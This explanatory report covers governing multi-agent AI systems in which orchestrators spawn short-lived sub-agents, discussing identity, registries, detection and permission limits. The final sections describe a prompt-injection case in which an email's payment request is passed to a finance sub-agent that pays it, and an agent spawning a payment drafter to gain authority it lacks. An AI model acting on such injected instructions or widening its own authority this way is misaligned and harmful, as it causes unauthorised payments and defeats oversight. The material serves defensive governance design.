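# Governing AI systems in which one agent creates and ends others

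## How one agent creates, directs and ends others

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model picks an action, the software carries it out and returns the result, and this repeats until the task is complete or something stops it. In many current systems, one agent can also create others. It splits a task into parts, starts a new agent for each part, collects the results and lets the new agents end. Coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor support this, and ServiceNow sells a version for other office work. Governing such a system means keeping track of who is acting, what each actor may do, how to stop it and who is accountable for the outcome, as organisations already do for staff and ordinary software. This is hard because most of the actors exist for only seconds or minutes, and often no person decided to create them.

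The harness is the software around the model. It runs the loop, turns the model's output into actions such as opening a file or querying a database, and can refuse an action that breaks a rule. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop as planning, acting and observing, and does not count a system without this loop as an agent. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research body, prepared the report for the Australian government in August, and much of the framework for what follows comes from it.

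An orchestrator is an agent that divides a task and hands out the parts to other agents. The agents it creates are called sub-agents, and creating one while the system is running is called spawning. The orchestrator and all its descendants form an agent tree.

For oversight, the difference between a template and an instance matters more than any of these terms. A template is a reusable definition that includes instructions, a model and a list of tools. An instance is one running sub-agent with its own start, end and actions. In Claude Code, a template is a short text file, and according to Anthropic's documentation, each call to that file creates a new instance rather than continuing an earlier one. A firm can therefore have a handful of templates and thousands of instances a day. Reid and colleagues point out that a flaw in a template appears identically in every instance made from it, so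 failures occur together, unlike the mistakes of employees who think independently.

### One spawn, step by step

What exactly does a parent decide when it spawns a child? Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AORCHESTRA*, reduce the decision to four parts, which they write as

Φ = (I, C, T, M).

I is the instruction, which states the objective and what counts as success. C is the context, the background the parent passes along. T is the set of tools the child may use, and M is the model that runs it. I and C are the child's working memory, and T and M are its capabilities. This split is useful for governance as well as engineering, because a harness can check the list of tools against a rule before the child starts, while the instruction and context are free text and much harder to check.

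In AOrchestra, the orchestrator creates a child by calling a tool named Delegate with the four parts filled in. The harness starts a fresh session of model M, gives it I and C to read, and connects it only to the tools in T. The child then runs its own loop for at most 50 steps. When it stops, the orchestrator receives a short summary of the result, any files or references the child produced, and error messages if it failed. The orchestrator adds this to its own record, then either delegates again or calls a second tool, Finish, which returns the final answer and ends the run. The orchestrator has only these two tools, so it never works on files or web pages itself. In many other systems, the orchestrator both delegates and acts.

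A child agent's run usually ends without intervention. *MS-EVAL* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test harness for measuring delegation, in which a run ends normally when the model produces a plain text answer with no further tool call. The harness stops a run only when something has gone wrong: after 100 steps, two hours, or six repetitive tool calls in a row.

How much context a parent passes to its child matters. Ruan and colleagues took 50 questions from GAIA, a test of general-assistant work such as searching and file handling, and varied only what the child received. They report that the system solved 96% of questions when the parent selected the relevant history, 86% when the child got only the instruction and 84% when it got everything. Those averages do not quite fit the paper's scores by difficulty level, which come to 46, 42 and 42 questions out of 50, or 92%, 84%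 and 84%. So the advantage of selecting the history may be only four questions. The result is still a reason to expect that parents will keep choosing what their children know, and that no two children made from the same template will start with quite the same information.

### Fixed or composed, one-off or persistent, flat or nested

Systems differ in how much of Φ a person decides in advance. In a fixed team, people write the roles beforehand. MetaGPT, an early example, has roles such as product manager and architect, which exchange work by set rules. At the other extreme, AOrchestra's orchestrator composes each sub-agent when it is needed, so no role exists before the call that creates it. Most products fall between the two. A Claude Code user typically writes the template, but the model writes the task message for each instance and can override the model setting. The model can also write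 a new template on request, which Anthropic says takes effect within seconds, without a restart.

Ruan and colleagues argue that a preset list of roles cannot cover the subtasks that arise in open-ended work, but their evidence is mixed. On 70 command-line tasks, their system, AOrchestra, solved 52.9% with Gemini 3 Flash, against 32.9% for Claude Code, which can spawn predefined sub-agents. When Claude Haiku 4.5 did the sub-agents' work, the scores were 35.7% and 34.3%, a difference of one task. Ding and colleagues, who tested only predefined sub-agents, found that specialist roles (a financial-market analyst, a report builder) worked better overall than general ones. This suggests that a firm could benefit from specialisation while keeping to written templates, without having agents create new roles during a task.

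A sub-agent that is said to have ended may only have stopped running for now. One-off sub-agents do their part, report and are gone, while persistent ones keep a name and a store of data. In Cloudflare's *Sub-agents*, part of the company's toolkit for building agents, a parent that asks for the same name twice gets the same child, with its own private database. Aborting the child stops the running instance but keeps the data, and the child restarts at the next request. Deleting it wipes the data too. In Claude Code, even a one-off sub-agent that has finished can resume under the same identifier with its whole history, and its transcript stays on disk for 30 days by default.

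Trees also differ in shape. In a flat tree only the orchestrator spawns. In a nested one, sub-agents spawn sub-agents of their own, and results travel upward one level at a time. OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication* is a clear case. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run for general errands, and in its trees each parent sees reports only from its direct children. Whatever a great-grandchild found has gone through two rewritings before the top of the tree receives it. The product's limits on spawning are settings that its operator can change:

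| Limit | Current default | Permitted range | Earlier default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth of nesting below the main agent | 5 | 1 to 5 | 1 |
| Active children per agent session | 5 | 1 to 20 | 5 |
| Child runs executing at once | 8 for each spawning session | not stated | 8 for all sessions together |

The last column shows how quickly such limits change. OpenClaw's *Sub-agents*, an older page of the same documentation, had nesting off by default, and an older copy of OpenClaw's limits page had a single allowance of eight shared by all agents. Now each nested orchestrator gets its own allowance of eight, and the documentation lists no separate number for the whole tree.

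Anthropic has both tightened and loosened Claude Code's limits on sub-agents, so a control based on last spring's defaults would already be out of date. It introduced nested sub-agents in June 2026 with a cap of five levels, and the default is now three. In August it removed a cap of 200 sub-agents per session. Besides the depth limit, the only remaining limit is a default of 20 sub-agents running at once, and a finished sub-agent that resumes takes a slot without being checked against it.

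### What delegation buys and what it costs

One reason to have an agent create others is speed, since several children can work at once. Another is that a long search fills a model's working text with material that makes its later decisions worse. A child can do the search instead and return a paragraph to the parent. A firm can also give a narrow job to a cheaper model, or to an instance with fewer tools.

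Whether delegation helps depends heavily on the model. Ding and colleagues ran eight models on 166 work tasks (course administration, online shops, stock-market data), once as a single agent and once with the option of delegating. Delegation raised the cost for nearly every model, by between $0.10 a task for GLM-5.3-Flash and $4.20 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the open-source models performed better with it. Qwen-3.8-Max, for instance, solved 10.2 percentage points more tasks for about a dollar more per task. The two closed models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, cost more, took more steps and solved fewer tasks, though newer models may behave differently. Only Kimi-K3 improved on success, speed and cost together, and it may have benefited from running on a harness adapted from its own maker's product.

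Unnecessary delegation explains some of the losses. The researchers had marked 77 of the tasks as ones that a single agent handles efficiently, and GPT-5.6 Sol spawned working sub-agents on 93.5% of them. This can't be the whole explanation, because MiniMax-M3 did so on only 9% and still did worse on the tasks it delegated. Good planning doesn't make delegation cheap either. When the researchers gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash an ideal plan for dividing the work, it matched the single agent's success rate in fewer steps, but the tasks it solved cost a little over three times as much.

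AOrchestra reports a larger gain in accuracy, at a larger multiple of the cost. Using Gemini 3 Flash throughout, Ruan and colleagues measured 80% on GAIA at $0.79 a question, against 49% at $0.07 for a plain single agent. That 79 cents may be negligible to a firm that pays people to do the same work. The over-delegation result also matters to whoever must account for these systems, because some of the instances in the record will have done nothing that their parent could not have done alone.

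### An insurer's claims system

In a hypothetical example, an insurer runs an orchestrator that handles one claim in 12 minutes. The orchestrator is allowed to read claim files, query the claims history, search the web and draft payments of up to $2,000. For each claim it creates three sub-agents, and one of those creates a fourth.

| Agent | Created by | Runs for | Works with |
|---|---|---|---|
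| Orchestrator | the firm's software, when a claim arrives | 12 minutes | claim files, claims history, web search, payment drafts up to $2,000 |
| File reader | orchestrator | 40 seconds | claim files |
| Fraud checker | orchestrator | 4 minutes | claims history, web search |
| Web searcher | fraud checker | 2 minutes | web search |
| Payment drafter | orchestrator | 30 seconds | payment drafts |

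To create the web searcher, the fraud checker writes an instruction (find out whether the repair shop on this invoice exists), passes the shop's name and address as context, grants web search as the only tool and picks an inexpensive model. Two minutes later, the web searcher has returned a paragraph and no longer exists.

The tree is small, only two levels deep, and would fit comfortably within OpenClaw's default limits, but the volume of claims makes the agents hard to watch. At 1,000 claims a day, the firm runs 5,000 instances, 4,000 of them sub-agents. If claims arrive evenly around the clock, about 13 instances are alive at any moment. Someone who checked the firm's registry, its record of agents with their owners and permissions, against what was running at noon would find about 13 instances, and by 12:15 all of them would have been replaced.

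Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the least common governance that binds any two interacting agents. Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent and can act on the whole system by its own authority. Under federated governance, several organisations put agents into a shared environment and accept common rules. In open environments, agents deal with unknown counterparties and there is no central authority. The insurer belongs to the first tier, and one of the examples Reid and colleagues give for that tier is an internal claims-processing pipeline. This ought to be the easiest case, because the firm can apply every control itself. They treat risks as cumulative, so whatever is difficult here is also difficult in the other two tiers.

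A system can cross this boundary without any decision by the insurer. If a claimant's personal agent fills in the form and answers follow-up questions, the insurer's agents are dealing with an agent that the insurer does not govern, and the system can then fail in ways that belong to the other tiers.

The example is also somewhat ahead of common practice. The Gradient Institute team consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups, and found that in mid-2026 few organisations were deliberately building systems of connected agents, with coding the main exception. In customer-facing systems, a routing agent sometimes passed a query to a specialist agent, but usually in a single hand-off with only one agent active at a time. The team's sample was small, and they describe it as a snapshot.

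### The actor that conventional oversight expects

Organisations have always had to coordinate imperfect actors, and much of how they do so also applies to AI agents. Reid and colleagues name narrow permissions, separation of duties and audit trails among the practices that firms can extend to agents without reinventing them. But these practices assume that the actor, like an employee or a payroll program, will still be there at the next review and was listed before it did anything. They also assume that a person set it up, chose its permissions and can explain the choice.

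The first part of it is already hard to apply to the insurer's orchestrator. People wrote the orchestrator's template and can list it, but each instance lasts only 12 minutes. A quarterly review of who can read the claims history will find the template but none of the 90,000 or so orchestrators that ran since the last review.

The orchestrator, rather than a human, set up the file reader. It wrote this instance's instruction and decided what background to give it, though a person may have written the template. The instance runs for only 40 seconds, barely long enough for a reviewer to open an alert and read it.

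Partway through its run, the fraud checker spawns a web searcher that the orchestrator did not specify in its call, so nobody could have listed all the agents in this tree before it ran. If results travel one level at a time, as they do in OpenClaw, the only information the orchestrator gets about the web search is what the fraud checker includes in its summary.

The payment drafter then drafts a payment of, say, $1,900 to a repair shop, based on what three other agents passed upward. When an auditor asks about the payment the following week, none of the instances involved still exists. They also can't face dismissal or liability, which give an employee reasons to be careful.

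When an employee leaves, a manager closes their account, but the harness shuts down 5,000 instances a day with nobody watching, and it may miss some. If the orchestrator crashes one minute into the fraud check, the fraud checker can run for another three minutes as an orphan, with no parent to report to but still able to query the claims history.

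## Identifying and registering agents that exist for minutes

To stop that orphaned fraud checker, someone has to know that it exists and which of the day's 1,000 fraud checkers it is. A name and a staff number are enough to identify an employee for years. A sub-agent's identity has to specify which template it came from, which instance of that template it is, who created it and whom it is working for.

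For one of the insurer's web searchers, the answers might be the web-search template, instance 7,412, the fraud checker on claim 311, and the claims department. An engineer who finds a bad instruction needs to know which template it came from. An operator who wants to stop one agent and leave the rest running needs to know the instance. An investigator who asks why the searcher could reach the web needs to know its creator, the fraud checker, which chose its tools. The claims department is the principal, the party on whose authority the agent acts. A firm has to know the principal before it can judge whether an agent should see a customer's file.

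### When two runs are the same agent

These answers are easy to give for an agent that starts, does one job and ends, but harder for agents that pause, split or change. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, study agents that can edit their own code, but most of their distinctions also fit ordinary sub-agents. They separate an agent's body, generation and authority. The body is the agent's content (code, prompts, policies, settings), which can be identified by a short fingerprint computed from the files. A generation is one authorised lifetime of a body, with at most one parent, a fresh number and a record of its creation. The authority is what that generation is currently allowed to do. Two generations can have identical bodies, since a firm can install the same software twice or restore it after withdrawing its permissions, so a fingerprint of the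 body can't identify a particular instance.

Claude Code allows a sub-agent to resume under its old identifier. Suppose the insurer's file reader finishes on Monday and resumes on Thursday, when the claimant disputes the decision. In between, someone has edited the template, and the new request comes from a different orchestrator. One identifier may then cover two sets of instructions and two requesters. The nearest operation in Zhu and Wang's scheme is rollback, which brings back an earlier body. The restored agent gets a new number and needs a new decision about its authority, and it does not get back any budget already spent. A similar rule could apply to a resumed sub-agent. It can keep its memory and old identifier, but each run needs its own entry with a start time, a requester and a template version.

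A fork copies one agent, including its history, into two that carry on separately. Each copy has an equal claim to be the original, so letting either keep the old identity would be arbitrary. Zhu and Wang retire the predecessor and activate the copies in a single step, giving each copy its own number and a share of the remaining allowance. In their example, an agent may spend 100 units on payments. If two copies each inherited that permission unchanged, together they could spend 200. Their operations don't include an ordinary spawn, after which the parent keeps working. A spawn fits only if the continuing parent counts as one of the copies and also takes a new number, so an orchestrator that spawns three times in 12 minutes would have to be renumbered three times.

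A change of model mid-task is less clear-cut. Suppose the fraud checker's model goes offline after two minutes and the harness moves the work to another one. The task, creator and principal stay the same, but any tests a reviewer relied on were run on the old model. Zhu and Wang would treat this as a replacement, because a generation's identity includes its security-relevant settings. The old generation has to lose its authority in the same step that activates the new one. If this takes two steps, a crash between them can leave both generations able to act.

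In *Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle*, Kang and Wang (2026) apply a similar rule to templates. A new model version gets a separate record, which is linked to the one it would replace and starts as an unapproved draft. For a fraud checker that runs for four minutes, a dated line in the instance's record is probably enough, provided both models had passed review for that template.

The last hard case is an instance with two parents. To save money, the insurer might let one web searcher answer questions from two fraud checkers working on different claims. The searcher would have one creator but work for two requesters. Zhu and Wang allow at most one parent per generation, and their model does not cover merging authority from several parents. Several agents may contribute to the same action, but that action must be valid under a single current grant. In practice, this means recording whom the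 work is for on each request rather than on the instance. Otherwise the searcher could use information it is allowed to see for one claim to answer a question about the other.

Zhu and Wang prove that their rules prevent duplicated and resurrected authority, provided that every sensitive action passes through a checkpoint outside the agents' control and that the records are authentic. They also ran 32 test decisions through two implementations, and all 64 results were as expected. The proof and tests are good evidence that the rules are coherent, but they don't show whether a firm could apply the rules to thousands of agents a day. The prototype also doesn't verify who is calling it.

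### Three records that share a name

"Agent registry" can mean at least three things. One is a catalogue of agent templates that people have reviewed and approved for use. Another is a directory of identities and permissions, which other systems consult when an agent asks for access. The third is a live record of which instances are running now, which ran earlier, and who started them. The insurer's catalogue would have five entries, one for each role, and so would its directory if each role had one identity. Its live record would gain 5,000 entries a day, or about one every 17 seconds.

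Vendors use the word "registry" for the catalogue, the directory or a mixture of the two. Microsoft has separate products for each, with Agent 365 as an inventory of all agents in an organisation and Entra as the identity directory. AWS's *agent-registry-control* describes a managed catalogue, and Google Cloud's *Use automatic registration for agents* describes one that adds agents automatically from deployments. HashiCorp's *Agent registry* is closer to a directory and is part of Vault, a product that stores passwords and keys and controls access to them.

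| Product | What gets an entry | Who approves it | Entry for a spawned instance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Agent 365 | Agents from Microsoft, partners and the organisation itself | An administrator, for submitted requests; Copilot Studio agents appear on creation | Not mentioned |
| Microsoft Entra Agent ID | Blueprints (templates that also hold credentials) and the identities made from them | People with set roles control blueprints; a blueprint can then create identities by itself | Possible, as a temporary identity |
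| Google Cloud Agent Registry | Agents deployed on supported services, or added by hand | No approval step described | Not mentioned |
| AWS Agent Registry | Published agents, tools and skills | A curator or administrator, unless automatic approval is on | Not mentioned |
| HashiCorp Vault | Vault identities enrolled as agents | Not described | Not mentioned |

Only Microsoft discusses spawned agents directly. In one of its design patterns, an orchestrator creates a temporary identity for a specific interaction, with permissions inherited from the blueprint, and deletes it when the session ends. Microsoft warns that this pattern adds an unpredictable delay. It also advises against creating an identity for every short-lived object at high volume, which it says "isn't practical with directory-level identities today". It recommends shared identities instead, with the application keeping the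 session identifiers, and says that copies of the same agent running side by side should also share one identity.

A Microsoft page of best practices recommends a unique identity for each agent instance. This agrees with the design patterns only if "instance" means an agent with its own role, not one running copy. Microsoft's administration pages use "agent instance" in a third sense, for an agent extended with a particular Microsoft toolkit. A buyer who asks whether every instance gets an identity could easily be told yes, truthfully, even if no spawned sub-agent gets one.

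The limits on volume are also unclear. According to one Microsoft page, the account through which a blueprint acts is limited to 250 agent identity creations. Microsoft's FAQ describes the cap as 250 identities per blueprint, and applies it only to other companies' platforms acting without a signed-in user. If the cap counts every creation, an insurer that gave each of its 4,000 daily sub-agents an identity from one blueprint would reach it in 90 minutes. If it counts only identities that exist at the same time, the insurer would stay far below it, provided it deleted each one promptly. Microsoft also warns that creating these objects in quick succession can fail, and suggests retrying with increasingly long waits, which is awkward for a payment drafter that runs for 30 seconds.

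A person decides whether to admit a blueprint, but no one approves each identity created from it. Microsoft gives every blueprint's account the right to create identities automatically, and an administrator can't withdraw that right without disabling or removing the account. Microsoft does require each identity to have a sponsor, a business owner, when it is created, and the audit log records each creation. By default, though, the log lists agent identities' actions under "service principals", the type it also uses for ordinary software.

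Google ties registry entries to deployments. Agents on Google's own Agent Runtime get an entry by default, while those on its other hosting services need a label or a flag. It is unclear whether a sub-agent that an orchestrator starts inside an existing deployment gets an entry, because Google Cloud doesn't mention the case. For agents that don't use Agent2Agent, a protocol through which agents describe themselves to one another, the automatic entry lacks even the agent's address and identity. Automatic registration also covers only one central project. Google Cloud's *Register agents* says customers must add agents in other projects by hand before the central gateway can locate and govern them.

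AWS asks publishers to submit a record, which a curator or administrator approves or rejects. A firm can also turn on automatic approval, so that submitting the record is enough. With the general release in August, AWS (2026) added automatic detection of agents on its own runtime and gateways across a whole organisation. During the April preview, according to InfoQ (2026), changing any record sent it back to draft for fresh approval. That rule is reasonable for a template that people edit once a month, but hard to reconcile with a coding agent that can write a new template and use it seconds later.

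Kang and Wang call such products passive catalogues because they record decisions made elsewhere. In their own test on AWS, with six agents for human-resources work, a record could advance only on the basis of test scores, and full publication also required a person's approval. The system flagged any published agent that had gone seven days without a new test. One agent scored 0.80 on correctness in the first round, below the stated minimum of 0.90, but the results still list it as a pass.

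HashiCorp's Vault allows one record per identity, with an optional owner field and no field for a parent or template. If nobody registers an identity as an agent, Vault treats it as an ordinary client and doesn't apply its agent-specific rules. An unregistered agent therefore has fewer restrictions than a registered one, unless the firm adds a rule of its own.

### What a snapshot finds

Could a firm skip the live record and just look at what's running from time to time? The insurer's four sub-agents run for 430 seconds per claim in total. At 1,000 claims a day that makes 430,000 seconds of running time, spread over a day of 86,400 seconds. On average, then,

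430,000 ÷ 86,400 ≈ 5

sub-agents are alive at any moment, out of 4,000 a day. The other eight or so agents in a snapshot are orchestrators.

Repeated scans help less than one might expect. If claims arrive evenly, a scan every T seconds catches a given agent that lives for d seconds with probability d/T, as long as d is shorter than T. An hourly scan does this well:

| Sub-agent | Runs for | Chance of catching a given one | Expected catch, out of 1,000 a day |
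|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud checker | 4 minutes | 1 in 15 | 67 |
| Web searcher | 2 minutes | 1 in 30 | 33 |
| File reader | 40 seconds | 1 in 90 | 11 |
| Payment drafter | 30 seconds | 1 in 120 | 8 |

That makes about 119 sub-agents a day, or 3%. The sample also over-represents the longest-lived agents, and the payment drafter, which handles money, is the least likely to appear. To be sure of catching every payment drafter, the firm would have to scan every 30 seconds, or 2,880 times a day.

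Regular schedules can cause scans to miss even more agents. If the insurer released its claims in a batch on the hour and scanned at half past, every agent would have finished 18 minutes before the scan, so the inventory would always be empty.

A record written at creation avoids all this, because the harness starts each child and can add a line when it does. Even at a kilobyte per line, 4,000 sub-agents a day would produce only four megabytes of records.

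### Agents that nobody registered

A record written by the harness covers only agents that run in that harness. Employees also install agents on their own machines or write small ones themselves, and finding those requires searching the machines. In *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) describe a detector they built for Windows laptops and tested in November. It runs every hour and looks for a program that both connects to a known AI service and runs commands on the machine. It combines this with evidence from settings, installed software and past activity.

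The connection to an AI service matters because behaviour alone does not reliably identify agents. Canale and Soulis wrote 12 synthetic agents and made "twins" of three of them by connecting the same scripts to an ordinary web service instead of an AI provider. Their nine harmless workloads included these twins and routine developer tasks such as installing packages. A rule based only on the presence of an encrypted connection and a command shell wrongly flagged all three twins and one package installation, and missed two of the agents.

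The researchers ran the whole set five times. Their detector found each of the 12 agents in most of the runs, although it found two of them in only three, and it flagged none of the harmless programs. In a second series with administrator rights, it found 11 of the 12.

These scores overstate the detector's accuracy, as Canale and Soulis acknowledge. They had corrected the detector after seeing earlier results on the same programs, so five of the 21 cases were no longer fair tests. Everything ran on one laptop, and the scans came within seconds of each agent's start. With so few cases, the statistical range for the share of correct alerts is 74% to 100%.

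The timing tests are more useful for short-lived agents. Canale and Soulis scanned 40 times, at random moments, for an agent that called its model every ten seconds and closed the connection after five. The detector reported it 15 times. On the main bench, where the scans and the agent's calls both came at regular intervals, it caught the same agent in three of five runs in one series and in none in the other, depending on whether the last scan came just before or just after the connection closed. It missed an agent that ran for five seconds and ended before the scan. The machine's history, read with administrator rights, did show that Python had run, but many harmless scripts leave the same record.

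The detector can also lose track of long connections. Many AI providers share network addresses with unrelated services, so the detector relies on Windows still having a record of which name the program looked up. In tests with four such providers, it could no longer attribute any connection after 295 seconds, even though all the agents stayed connected.

The study leaves out the cloud, so none of this would help with the insurer's claims system if it runs there. The detector also works on processes, so if a harness runs several sub-agents inside one process, a single alert could represent the whole tree of agents.

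Canale and Soulis also offer a model of why unapproved tools might multiply. Let X be the stock of unapproved scripts, automations and similar items in a given month, and A the number of employees using unapproved agents. Then

X(next month) = (1 − δ + σφ) · X + ρ · A

where δ is the share of items the organisation retires or people abandon each month, φ is the share of items that are themselves agents, σ is the number of new items each of those creates per month, and ρ is the number that each employee's agent creates. If σφ is smaller than δ, the stock levels off. If it is larger, the stock grows exponentially, however many employees there are.

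In the illustration, σφ is 0.10 a month. With δ at 0.05, the stock eventually grows by about 5% a month and doubles in roughly 14 months. If δ is raised to 0.15, the stock stops growing, but it levels off at ten items per employee, ten times the level without agents.

The numbers are invented to show the shape of the curve. The researchers know of no measurement of σ, and they don't claim that any organisation is above the threshold. Sub-agents that end after two minutes would hardly count in this model, since they shut down on their own. But the things they leave behind, such as scheduled scripts and new templates, accumulate, and a firm could look for those without hurrying because they remain in place.

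People who do this work want an inventory first. In *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) interviewed ten practitioners at companies that were expanding their use of agents. They report near-universal agreement that a firm needs a list of which agents exist, who owns them, where they run and whether they are active. Ten interviews are few, and both researchers work for Credo AI, which sells AI governance software. They also surveyed 370 executives, but the results they report concern other controls, such as automatic blocking of agents that break policy, which 80.2% rated critical or highly critical. The interviewees worried mostly about agents that employees build with simple tools and leave running, so their agreement doesn't settle whether every spawned instance belongs on the list.

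Figures on how much AI use firms miss are weaker still. Canale and Soulis cite a vendor's estimate that security teams see about a third of their organisation's AI use. The vendor based the estimate on customers of its own discovery product, who presumably bought it because they suspected they were missing some.

### Register each instance, or only its template?

A firm could go further than logging and withhold an agent's credential, the key or token it needs to open a file or call a service, until the agent is registered. The register would then include every agent that received a credential, however briefly it existed.

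*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a version of this that reaches beyond one company. In its Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), every agent has an entry in a legal register, tied to a responsible person or organisation. When an agent creates another, it must add a child entry under its own. Before the child can start, a software checkpoint compares the request with a policy that people wrote in advance. The policy sets how many children the agent may create, how many levels deep the chain of children may go, which models and machines they may run on, and what permissions they may have. The checkpoint also blocks requests from any child without an entry, and banks, airlines or government departments that join the scheme would turn such a child away. When the child's task is complete, the system decommissions it under the same policy.

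AULA has not yet been tested in practice. Blycha and colleagues plan a simulation to compare controls on every child with controls on the group as a whole. They accept that the scheme cannot stop someone from copying a freely available model to hardware outside it, though such a copy would get less from organisations that check registration. A more ordinary gap arises inside a single firm when an unregistered child passes a question to its parent and the parent asks it as its own, because the request then arrives with a valid entry. Refusing unregistered children works only if the harness controls every way of starting a child.

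Registering every instance in a central directory also has drawbacks. The insurer would add nearly 1.5 million sub-agent entries a year. Each child would have to wait for the directory before starting, and a directory outage would stop all claims. A person wouldn't review the entries, since a new one would appear about every 22 seconds. An entry would show only that software had checked the child against a policy, which is useful, but people may assume that a registered agent has been approved by a person.

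The alternative is to register the templates and log the instances, which is close to what Microsoft recommends for high volumes. Five templates are few enough for someone to read carefully. But an ordinary log doesn't prevent any action, and a template leaves out the instruction and background that a parent writes for each child. If the instances share an identity, the claims database also can't block one misbehaving fraud checker without blocking all of them, unless the harness passes along the session identifier and the database checks it.

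For a system that one organisation runs, combining the two approaches looks better than using either alone. People approve the templates, and the directory holds one identity for each role. The harness writes a line for each new instance, recording its template version, creator and principal, and releases the child's credential only once that line is saved. Each child must therefore be registered before it gets access, but doesn't need its own directory entry. Separate temporary identities could then go to the few roles where a mistake is expensive, such as the payment drafter. Those roles alone would need 1,000 identities a day, and if Microsoft's cap counts creations, one blueprint would reach it in six hours.

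This arrangement depends on having templates. In a system like AOrchestra, the orchestrator composes each sub-agent during the task, so people can approve only the limits on what it may compose. The line the harness writes must then include the full specification (instruction, context, tools and model), because it can't be recovered later from a template.

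## Which permissions a sub-agent should receive

Before the harness releases a credential to a new sub-agent, someone has to decide what that credential will give access to. The insurer could follow any of four rules. The sub-agent could use its parent's credential, get its own credential with a copy of the parent's permissions, get a fixed set of permissions for its role, or get a smaller set for its current task.

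### Four rules applied to one claim

Write F for reading claim files, H for querying the claims history, W for searching the web and D(2,000) for drafting payments of up to $2,000. The orchestrator holds all four. On claim 311, where the repair invoice comes to $1,900, the rules give the sub-agents these sets:

| Sub-agent | Parent's credential | Copy of parent's permissions | Fixed set for the role | Subset for this task |
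|---|---|---|---|---|
| File reader | F, H, W, D(2,000) | F, H, W, D(2,000) | F | F, for claim 311 only |
| Fraud checker | F, H, W, D(2,000) | F, H, W, D(2,000) | H, W | H, for this claimant and repair shop; W |
| Web searcher | F, H, W, D(2,000) | F, H, W, D(2,000) | W | W, up to ten searches |
| Payment drafter | F, H, W, D(2,000) | F, H, W, D(2,000) | D(2,000) | D(1,900), once, to this repair shop |

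If the agents share a credential or receive copied permissions, all five can draft payments. The web searcher is the most worrying because it reads pages that strangers wrote.

Sharing and copying give the same permissions, but copying gives each agent its own credential, so the firm can block one agent without blocking the rest. An O'Reilly article describes shared credentials as a common problem with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used specification for connecting agents to tools. When one agent delegates to another, either it passes on its original token, which gives the second agent too much access, or it passes no token, and nobody can track what the second agent did. The article's author is developing a rival kind of token and so has an interest in the problem, but the description fits the insurer well.

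People can review fixed sets of permissions before any agent runs. Amazon's Bedrock Agents platform takes roughly this approach, according to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources. One agent calls another under permissions attached to a role, not under a narrowed version of the permissions the user delegated. But a role's permissions have to cover every task the role might get, so the file reader on claim 311 could also open every other customer's file.

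Task-specific subsets of permissions are the most restrictive, but they require working out a new subset 4,000 times a day. The claims database also has to support permissions for individual claims, which an older system may not.

### A ceiling on what the child may do

Most proposals start from attenuation, the rule that a child may do nothing its parent may not. If P(x) is the set of actions that agent x may take, the rule is

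P(child) ⊆ P(parent).

The symbol ⊆ allows the two sets to be equal. If the harness applies the rule at every spawn, then

P(web searcher) ⊆ P(fraud checker) ⊆ P(orchestrator),

and no chain of spawns, however long, can end in an agent with more authority than the one at the top.

Attenuation sets only an upper limit, regardless of what the task needs. Least privilege, a much older security principle, gives an agent only the permissions its task needs. The copied sets in the table satisfy attenuation, yet the file reader has four permissions and needs one. The O'Reilly article calls for a sub-agent to have strictly fewer permissions than its parent, "never the same set", but this doesn't help much. Removing web search from a copied payment drafter would meet the requirement and still leave it able to read every claim file. The requirement would also prevent a web searcher with a single permission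 from handing half its searches to a second searcher, unless the harness counted permission to run five searches as smaller than permission to run ten.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a framework from Google DeepMind, come closer to least privilege. They want a parent to pass on only the resources that the sub-task requires, down to particular rows of a table or a single function. One way to approach this is to combine three limits:

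P(child) = P(parent) ∩ R ∩ T

R is the set of actions that people approved for the role, and T is the set that the parent requests for this task. The harness keeps only the actions that appear in all three sets. A careless or manipulated parent can ask for too much in T, but the sub-agent still receives nothing outside R. For the payment drafter on claim 311, R allows drafts of up to $2,000 to anyone and T allows one draft of up to $1,900 to one repair shop, so the drafter receives T.

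How much this achieves depends on what counts as an action. If the sets contain only the names of tools, the fixed sets and the task-specific sets in the table are identical. Surapani and colleagues want to limit which tools an agent can see, allow a tool only when the current step needs it, and restrict the arguments it may use (such as a recipient or an amount), how much data comes back, and what the agent may pass on to others.

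### When an agent acts for the wrong requester

Even a well-chosen set of permissions leaves open on whose behalf an agent uses them. A confused deputy is an agent that uses its own permissions for a requester who lacks them. To explain how this happens, Surapani and colleagues arrange the principals in five layers:

- the person whose request or data starts the work (here, the claimant)
- the organisation that runs the agents (the insurer)
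- the orchestrator
- the sub-agents
- the tools and services they use, such as the claims database and the web

Authority should decrease as it passes from an agent to the sub-agents it creates. But agents also read web pages and documents, and a model may treat a sentence in a document as an instruction from someone entitled to give it.

In one example, a user asks an orchestrator to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one of the emails contains a request for a payment. The orchestrator passes the request to a finance sub-agent without mentioning that the user authorised only reading. The finance sub-agent has a valid credential, so the payment service accepts its call. The service can verify which agent made the call, but it cannot detect that the request came from a stranger's email.

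Attenuation would stop this only if the orchestrator held read-only permissions for the task and created the finance agent itself. If the finance agent already exists and has permissions of its own, the orchestrator's permissions don't limit it.

An agent can also create its own deputy. Suppose the insurer gives each role a fixed set of permissions and lets any agent create any role. The fraud checker can't draft payments, but if it reads a web page and concludes that the insurer owes the repair shop $1,900, it can create a payment drafter, which gets D(2,000) from its role, and tell the drafter what to draft. The fraud checker has used only its right to create agents, and the payment drafter has stayed within its role. Attenuation does prevent this, because the fraud checker's own set contains only H and W, so the harness won't grant D(2,000).

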